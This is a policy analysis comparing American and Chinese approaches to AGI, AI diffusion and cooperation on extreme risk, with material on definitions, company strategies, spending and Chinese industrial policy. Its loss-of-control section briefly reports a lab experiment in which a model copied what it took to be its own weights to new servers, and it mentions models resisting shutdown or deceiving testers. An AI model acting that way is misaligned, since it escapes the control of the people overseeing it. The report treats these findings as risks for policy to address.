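# American and Chinese Approaches to AI and the Prospects for Cooperation on Extreme Risk

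## What do AGI, loss of control and extreme risk mean, and who decides in each country?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and analysts in both countries commonly say they want different things from the technology. On this account, American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person, while China puts AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes American spending on computing power as a bet on AGI and contrasts it with a Chinese plan, backed by incentives and sanctions, to spread AI through industry.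 The same contrast circulates in China. Xi Chunying (席春迎, 2026), in *美国在造上帝，中国在找落地*, took the title and theme from a Chinese AI company founder's remark that America is building God while China is looking for uses. Xi Chunying concedes that the remark is not a rigorous scholarly finding.

Some papers that draw the contrast also qualify it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts it sharply, then names two exceptions who both talk about AGI, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but argues that the framing hides other questions, such as how well each economy can absorb AI. The contrast therefore needs testing, as does the idea, often paired with it, that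 a country's aims explain how seriously it takes the danger of AI escaping human control. Both tests depend on terms that the two sides do not always use in the same way.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, describes it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, uses a stricter definition, repeated in its *Two Loops* (2026), under which AGI would also outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that could do the desk work of a tax accountant, a structural engineer, a translator and nearly everyone else who works at a desk would meet the report's definition, but it would meet the commission's only if it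 also outperformed the best people in those jobs.

The commission distinguishes AGI from a Chinese notion of "general AI", meaning broad capability that serves goals such as manufacturing productivity. The distinction is hard to apply because the ordinary Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either. Xi Chunying uses it for exactly what Silicon Valley is trying to build. A Chinese plan that promotes *tongyong rengong zhineng* may or may not be promoting AGI in the American sense.

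Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, as chess programs already are in chess. Since September 2026 the White House has also used the term for AI in general. It said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's English text still used "AI". It announced an "AI Dialogue" from the State Council, China's cabinet, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). An American official who now speaks of the risks of SI may therefore mean the risks of any AI, including today's chatbots.

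Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor great intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of collecting the coin, and the two had looked the same throughout training.

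Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The same review reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed with the access to do so. Researchers have seen some of these elements in the laboratory. In one experiment, a model that was given the opportunity copied what had been presented to it as its own code and weights to new servers. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

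Their definitions of loss of control also differ in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and cases where AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence until nobody can take it back. The international review treats that kind of gradual dependence separately, as "passive" loss of control. Two officials who both say they fear loss of control could therefore be thinking of different events.

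Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. For example, a model might write the training code for its successor, which might write better code for the model after that. Some Chinese researchers share American worries about this. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper co-authored by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese laboratory, about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Gao and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

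In the AI industry, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gave as examples Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the model's maker cannot recall it. Alibaba's Qwen models are the best-known family, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on them for customer service, as Brookings notes.

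Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. A data centre with a few hundred thousand such chips has a large amount of it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. For example, a factory that installs an AI camera to spot defective parts contributes to diffusion without advancing the frontier. Diffusion is the purpose of AI Plus, the Chinese government's August 2025 programme. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the programme aims to deploy AI applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy within five years.

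### Three extreme risks

An extreme risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Discussions between Americans and Chinese often treat three such dangers as one: misuse by criminals or terrorists, accidents or escalation in military use, and loss of control. The distinction matters because the dangers differ in who would be harmed. A government has a much stronger selfish reason to want its rival to be careful if it would itself suffer from the rival's mistakes.

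Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. An epidemic would spread across borders regardless of where the terrorist or the model came from, which is why Singer argues that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophe anywhere. By contrast, the large-scale AI attacks on American banks that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has warned of could leave Chinese banks untouched, at least until somebody turned the same tools on them. Neither government gains from arming groups it does not control, so their interests overlap considerably, and they overlap most on biological weapons.

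Military accidents involve the governments themselves. An automated warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack, or a cyber weapon might spread into a network that commands nuclear forces, and an officer might respond before anyone had checked. This harm inherently crosses borders, and a war between the two countries would affect many others. Both governments therefore want to avoid such accidents, and in late 2024 their presidents said jointly that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Each would like the other's systems to be reliable enough not to start a war by mistake, though less capable than its own. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written exchange among China specialists in 2026, judged that military applications are where the two nations most genuinely race each other.

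Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intended, and that harm could cross borders if, for example, a system copied itself onto rented servers abroad. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) gives the risk of catastrophes spilling across borders as a reason for the two governments to make each other's systems safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise treats the safety of AI systems as an American concern wherever they are built. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren report telling their hosts in Shanghai and Beijing that neither country could manage such risks alone.

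Their argument is strongest for sudden and severe cases. If engineers contain a runaway system inside one company's data centre, the accident remains domestic. One country could also gradually hand over far more decisions to AI than the other. A shared danger gives the two governments a shared interest only if both believe in it, and that belief is harder to establish for loss of control than for terrorism.

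These dangers can occur together, since a person may instruct an AI system to evade control, but a promise about one of them need not cover the rest. In an interview on the sidelines of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, quoted by ChinaFile, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors". Taken literally, that protocol would address misuse, but would not oblige either side to report that a company's own model had resisted shutdown.

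### Anquan

Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to say "safety" when something might fail, like an aircraft engine, and "security" when someone might attack it, a distinction that the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Sheehan points out that because the meaning in Chinese depends on context, AI *anquan* can refer to catastrophic risk, protecting models from hackers, or controlling politically sensitive content.

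The meaning of *anquan* affects how analysts read a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The English version calls it a set of AI "safety and security" commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus with foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville, in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), urged caution and pointed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in March 2025 with input from 10 of the signatories. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. *Translation Snapshot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also connects the standards with the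 leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

This is good evidence of what the regulator meant by *anquan* in those standards, but weaker evidence of what the companies meant in the pledge, and it doesn't establish what the word means elsewhere. In July 2024 a major Party document called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan observed that the call appears in a passage on disasters and public health, after food and drug safety, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. In that passage, *anquan* seems to mean safety from large-scale threats to the public.

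A joint statement of two or three sentences gives too little context to show which meaning is intended. If the governments promise to exchange information on "AI safety", American officials may expect to hear about models that deceive their testers, while Chinese officials may believe they have agreed to discuss hacking or harmful content. Official Chinese translations do not resolve the ambiguity. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, uses "safety" in its English title but calls for equal emphasis on "development and security" in the text. English usage is shifting too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

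Experts have tried to deal with the problem in Track 2 talks, whose participants do not represent their governments. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began one such series in 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The two teams decided to write parallel glossaries, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. At a round in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Parallel glossaries let a negotiator find out what the other side thinks it is promising, though they do not give the two sides a common definition.

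### Who decides

Sheehan expects the decisions with the greatest effect on AI safety to come from within the two countries and not from agreements between them. In neither country does one body take all of those decisions. In the United States the main actors are these:

- The White House directs federal agencies, negotiates with Beijing and issues executive orders, including one in 2026 that introduced voluntary government oversight of new models for 30 days before release.
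- The Treasury imposes financial sanctions and can restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Its secretary has also spoken for the administration on AI talks with China.
- The Department of Commerce decides, through export licences, which advanced chips companies may sell to China.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within Commerce, tests models and leads work on technical standards, but has no power of its own to forbid a release.
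- Congress can make testing compulsory, fund agencies and override state laws, and the Senate must consent to any treaty.
- The states can regulate developers where Congress has not stopped them. California and New York both have laws on frontier AI.
- The leading companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide what to train and when to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public and give access to selected organisations.

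In China the Party stands above the state, and the main actors are these:

- The Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction that everyone else must follow. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that its AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017.
- The State Council turns that direction into national programmes such as AI Plus.
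- The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, steers investment and coordinates how ministries and provinces carry out the plans.
- The Cyberspace Administration decides whether a model may legally launch, because developers must first file it with the regulator and meet its standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology shapes research programmes and ethical guidance, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets policy for manufacturers and the electronics industry.
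- State-backed laboratories choose which dangers to study and how to test for them. Shanghai AI Lab has its own evaluations for extreme risks. Several institutions also launched the China AI Safety & Development Association in 2025, which *AI Safety in China #19* describes as the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute.
- Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba set their own research aims and decide whether to publish their weights, within the regulator's limits.

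Policymakers in the two countries also hear from different people. Sheehan observed in 2024 that technology executives often dominate the American debate, while in China senior academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders keep a lower profile. An American who wants to know how Beijing will regulate AI might therefore learn more from a dean at Tsinghua than from the head of a start-up.

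The difference in formal powers matters more for any agreement. Beijing already has a procedure for inspecting models before launch, which it has used largely to police content, and it could add tests for extreme risks. Washington relies mostly on companies' consent. If the White House promises to warn China of a serious AI incident, it will depend on the company involved to report it, because the company's own engineers will usually be the first to know.

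## Is the United States set on reaching AGI first?

Several American companies are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, and say so in their documents. The federal government says it wants to beat China at AI, which is a much less specific goal.

### The companies' goals

OpenAI has the most explicit goal. In its charter, it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed to trying to build it. This definition is easier to meet than the congressional commission's, since a system could do most paid work better than people without matching the best mathematicians.

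OpenAI now uses the term AGI less. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, but named AGI only twice. Euronews (2026) read the new text as a retreat from the goal. The wording fits that reading, but the company's research plans suggest it is still pursuing AGI. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

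Anthropic avoids the term AGI, but it is building much the same thing as OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", which he described in a 2024 essay as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Anthropic is the most openly uneasy about building them, and in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

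In April 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post that described AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks and said it could arrive within years. Meta uses the term superintelligence instead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would offer everyone a personal one. He described something closer to a very good assistant than to a machine that does all the world's work.

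### The spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these, so part of the spending on it appears in other firms' accounts.

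The Council on Foreign Relations calls this spending a bet on AGI, but the companies mostly justify it to investors by citing customer demand. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence alongside each company's results, counted none for Amazon or Google, even though Google owns a laboratory working towards AGI.

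The two explanations are compatible, because a company can use the same chips to train a more capable model or to answer customers' questions. But a listed company would find it hard to keep spending purely to reach AGI first, because investors may sell its shares when results disappoint. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion in market value in a day when its October results fell short of expectations, despite growth in its cloud business.

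### How much AI research does AI already do?

Research spending is better evidence of the AGI aim than data centres are, and two companies have published relevant measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. By late summer Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026). That share is Anthropic's own estimate, which relies on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

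By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) OpenAI's figure measures how long the agents ran and is weak evidence of what they achieved. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

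AI agents perform unevenly across research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks related to running models efficiently.

Zuckerberg wrote only of "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves. Google DeepMind has offered a smaller but more concrete example. In 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, had sped up one component of the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

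None of these figures measures the speed of research as a whole. Anthropic came closest in its August risk report, where it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Yet Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's code.

### Why a small lead can look decisive

In most industries, a company that is six months behind can expect to be about six months behind next year too. That would no longer hold under recursive self-improvement, an idea that *RSI Is the New AGI* traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

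As a made-up example, suppose that two laboratories are racing, that each major improvement in AI takes six months of research, and that one laboratory is one improvement ahead. If research speed stays the same, the leader will always be one improvement ahead. Now suppose that each improvement doubles the speed of the research that follows. The leader makes its next improvement in three months, the one after in six weeks and the one after that in about three. After a little over five months, the rival is still working on the improvement that the leader had at the start. No real laboratory could keep this up, but mathematically the leader would make infinitely many improvements before the six months were up, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on adds up to 6.

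If that lead also brought military and economic power, the rival might never recover. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who expects it will think that a delay of a few months could leave their country permanently behind. Some people in the industry expect the feedback to begin soon. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

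Early access and money could widen a lead even before then. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that a laboratory can use its best models for research before anyone outside has them. It also needs enough money to run them. By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

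The argument depends on several assumptions, the first being that nothing else slows the research down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 per cent at their old pace, research would go only five times faster. This is already happening on a small scale at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Experiments also need chips, however clever the researcher. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agents, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full self-improvement possible soon but not inevitable.

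To stay ahead, a leader must also keep rivals from copying its advances. One contributor to ChinaFile argues that Chinese laboratories distil some abilities from American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This helps a follower catch up, but the same contributor thinks the gap is widening. A company that keeps its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, also gives rivals less to copy.

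Finally, the lead would belong to a company. Another ChinaFile contributor doubts that one firm's technical edge automatically serves the national interest and calls the idea of a national lead in AGI fundamentally speculative. The American government would have to take control of the system, or at least direct its use, before OpenAI's lead became a lead for the United States. The argument is coherent, and there is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that a few months' lead would settle the contest between the two countries.

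### What the federal government wants

Some critics believe that American officials are guided by the idea that the country whose company reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) makes this case. Its main evidence is the Biden administration's export controls on chips.

The clearest official support for that reading came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its first recommendation to Congress. The proposal was looser than the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret under military direction. It included long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority for AI in defence supply chains.

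Congress did not create the programme. The defence act it passed in December 2025 mentions AGI only where it requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study the most advanced AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and federal data to speed up their research. He likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose differs from that of the proposed AGI programme. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had argued most publicly for the AGI programme, joined the State Department and in December 2025 launched a partnership with allied countries on chips and minerals.

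The administration's main statement of policy is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan's 30 policy headings can be sorted by their main purpose:

| Main purpose | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading use | 8 | Adoption by businesses, government and the military; exports to allies |
| Managing risk | 8 | Research on controlling AI, tests of frontier models, biosecurity |
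| Building infrastructure | 5 | Permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories |
| Reaching the frontier | 4 | Basic AI research, scientific datasets, removing regulation |
| Other | 5 | Four on export controls and Chinese influence, one on political bias in models |

Some headings could fit more than one row. Counting the four on China as part of the race to the frontier would double that row to eight, still about a quarter of the plan. None of the 30 headings is about AGI, and the term does not appear.

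The plan also rests on a different idea of winning. Its introduction predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On that view, a country wins by getting its chips, models and applications used everywhere, which takes years and has no definite end. The plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, ahead of any shortage of good models. China's AI Plus initiative has a similar emphasis on adoption.

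None of the main orders since then makes AGI a national goal, and neither does the order that created the Genesis Mission. In July 2025 Trump signed one order to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI and one against political bias in the models that agencies buy. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws in the name of "global AI dominance". After Mythos alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, he signed the order on voluntary oversight of models before release.

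At least one senior official rejected the AGI argument outright. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had proved wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels, whereas under the theory one should have pulled ahead. The measurements of 2026 have since made the theory look stronger, but his post is hard to reconcile with a government set on reaching AGI first.

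Trump's own remarks are less clear. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked the president whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He had already told reporters, "whoever wins with AI wins." This sounds like the decisive-advantage argument, and it has the same practical effect, since it treats any delay as helping China. But Trump did not mention AGI or say what winning would mean, and he could equally have been describing a race for markets.

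The White House habitually calls all AI "super intelligence", so its use of the term doesn't settle whether the United States is set on reaching AGI first. Trump has, however, plainly stated that he dislikes limits. Before Xi's visit in September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he would continue to oppose guardrails.

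### AI in American business

The American companies with the strongest AGI aims have built large businesses on everyday uses of AI, which they would be neglecting if the common picture were right. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion a year during the summer, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Anthropic had 6,000 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year.

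AI use across the whole economy is much lower than those sums might suggest. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent were two years later. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share was roughly 18 per cent at the end of 2025. The survey counts a corner shop and Walmart as one firm each, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is higher. The revenue figures suggest that use has grown considerably in 2026, though they include foreign customers.

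Many firms that use AI use it lightly. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 9 per cent of weekly users at typical business customers used plugins, which connect an AI agent to the company's own data and tools. The figure was 21 per cent at "frontier firms", the customers that get the most from OpenAI's products, and 95 per cent inside OpenAI.

AI is widely used in the United States, but its use is uneven and mostly left to the market. The Action Plan encourages adoption but sets no national target like the 90 per cent in China's AI Plus.

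### Who holds the AGI aim?

OpenAI is the most firmly committed to building AGI. It has a public definition of AGI, a target date for an automated researcher, and measurements of its progress. Google DeepMind and Meta share the goal, but Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and have shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic expects to build AGI and is working hard to do so, while saying that everyone should go more slowly. For Amazon and Microsoft, demand for cloud computing would justify much of the spending even if AGI never came.

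The federal government is at most weakly committed to reaching AGI first. It wants American AI to lead China's and to dominate world markets. When a commission asked it to go further, it responded by setting up a study committee. But because the government wants to stay ahead and dislikes limits, it will mostly leave the companies free to pursue AGI. Its position could change quickly in either direction. A federal budget for an AGI programme would be strong evidence that Washington had adopted the companies' goal, and a binding limit on automated AI research would be equally strong evidence that it had not.

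## Is China applying AI instead of pursuing AGI?

The Chinese government is mostly prioritising the application of AI over AGI, but China's leading laboratories are not. The government has a detailed programme for applying AI and says very little about AGI. Several of the companies whose models that programme depends on say AGI is their main aim, and one has set aside most of the money from a large fundraising for AI that improves itself.

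### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council issued AI Plus as "opinions", a type of document that sets priorities for ministries and provinces and leaves them to write the detailed measures. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The planned uses include crop breeding, assisted diagnosis, virtual teachers and disaster warnings. The plan aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

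These targets are vaguer than they look. The Carnegie Endowment took the second one to mean 90 per cent of large parts of the economy, but the text doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. It could be people, firms or devices sold. Phones, computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables all count as smart devices. China could claim success if nine in ten people owned a phone with an AI assistant, even if few factories had changed how they worked.

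AI Plus also calls for research on basic theory and new model architectures, as well as better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It lists these under "basic support capabilities", after the six fields of application.

The *15th Five-Year Plan*, which the national legislature passed in March 2026, extends the programme to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The new plan promises to "fully implement" AI Plus and sets more specific tasks in the same six fields, such as forecasting the output of new energy sources and regulating the power system. But none of its 20 headline indicators mentions AI. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is supposed to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030.

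Chorzempa also finds the plan strikingly similar to America's AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and spread. They differ most on the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles, while Beijing intends to buy, build and subsidise.

### How a target reaches a factory

Ministries first turn the general programme into plans for particular industries. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET) sets a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises that other manufacturers can copy. The planning agency and the energy regulator have issued a similar plan for energy. AI Plus also requires the creation of national pilot bases, shared sites where companies can test an application before full production.

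Chinese authorities also support AI financially. Some cities give small firms vouchers to spend on computing. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, reports that energy subsidies have cut power costs by up to half at some data centres using Chinese AI processors, and that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price preference for domestic products in government purchasing. Under such a rule, officials would treat a Chinese bid of 100 as 80, so it would beat a foreign bid of 90, though the government would still pay 100.

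Sun argues that the state seldom tells a company which model to build. Instead, it makes the choice it favours the cheapest one, and companies anticipate which choice that will be. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer known abroad as Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it.

The programme aims to spread uses of AI like one at Baosteel, a Chinese steelmaker. On a hot-rolling line, rollers squeeze slabs of steel into long, thin sheet. Software predicts how each slab will deform and sets the rollers to match, and the mill has to scrap some of the steel when the predictions are wrong. Baosteel used Huawei's Pangu model to improve the predictions on one line. In June 2024 Huawei projected that the line would produce over 20,000 extra tonnes a year, worth more than 90 million yuan, or about $12 million.

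That comes to about 4,500 yuan a tonne, which is close to the selling price of steel, so the figure looks more like revenue than profit. The figure is also a supplier's forecast. For a line that rolls around four million tonnes a year, the gain would be 0.5 per cent. Most industrial uses of AI offer improvements of roughly this kind, which do not require AGI and matter to the economy only when thousands of plants adopt them.

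### How much AI do Chinese organisations use?

Chinese consumers have adopted AI quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier and more than a third of the population. The count gives little information about how often they use it or for what.

China also seems to be ahead in some physical uses of AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in DigiChina that robotaxis were operating in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators had allowed commercial services in only six. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Many of those robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but a factory that already has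 robots and sensors will find it easier to add AI later.

The evidence on businesses is much weaker. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 18 per cent of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey, which also covers small firms and other industries.

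International surveys haven't settled whether companies use AI more in China or the United States. In a 2022 IBM survey, nearly 60 per cent of IT professionals in China said their companies actively used AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Two years later, McKinsey put the share of organisations using AI at 75 per cent in Greater China and 82 per cent in North America. Both surveys' American figures were many times higher than the Census Bureau's at the time, so the surveys probably reached unusually advanced firms or counted very light use.

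Another reason to doubt official Chinese figures is that local officials' careers can depend on them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in DigiChina how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to demand or whether the grid could supply them. The government is now trying to curb this through the five-year plan. Officials facing the same incentives could count trivial uses of AI to meet adoption targets.

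Schaefer's comparison of cloud use, unlike the robotaxi example, suggests that China trails the United States in applying AI. A state-backed research institute puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Many Chinese state-owned companies and agencies run their own small installations, which use scarce AI chips less efficiently than a large cloud provider would. Cloud services are also the easiest way for an ordinary firm to use an advanced model, so low cloud use probably slows adoption throughout the economy.

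### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that adoption matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the technologies that most affect the balance of power are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computing, whose benefits arrive over decades as ordinary industries learn to use them. The country that spreads them most widely therefore gains the most, even if another country invented them. The more familiar account is that a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry and taking the early profits.

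He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, which on the first account should have made it the leading industrial power. But the United States overtook Britain instead, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because computing spread more widely through the American economy.

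If Ding is right, AI Plus is a sensible strategy, but he has also argued that China is poorly placed to carry it out. In a 2023 article he described a "diffusion deficit", meaning that China ranked much higher on measures of invention, such as research spending and patents, than on measures of how widely its economy used new technology. He also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who published at leading AI conferences, compared with 29 in China. He cares about the number of universities because a few top laboratories cannot train the engineers that thousands of ordinary companies need.

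The five-year plan gives some support to this diagnosis. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in DigiChina that state universities and institutes, rather than companies, produce a far larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that their findings often fail to reach businesses. The plan devotes a whole chapter to putting companies at the centre of innovation, which Murphy reads as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

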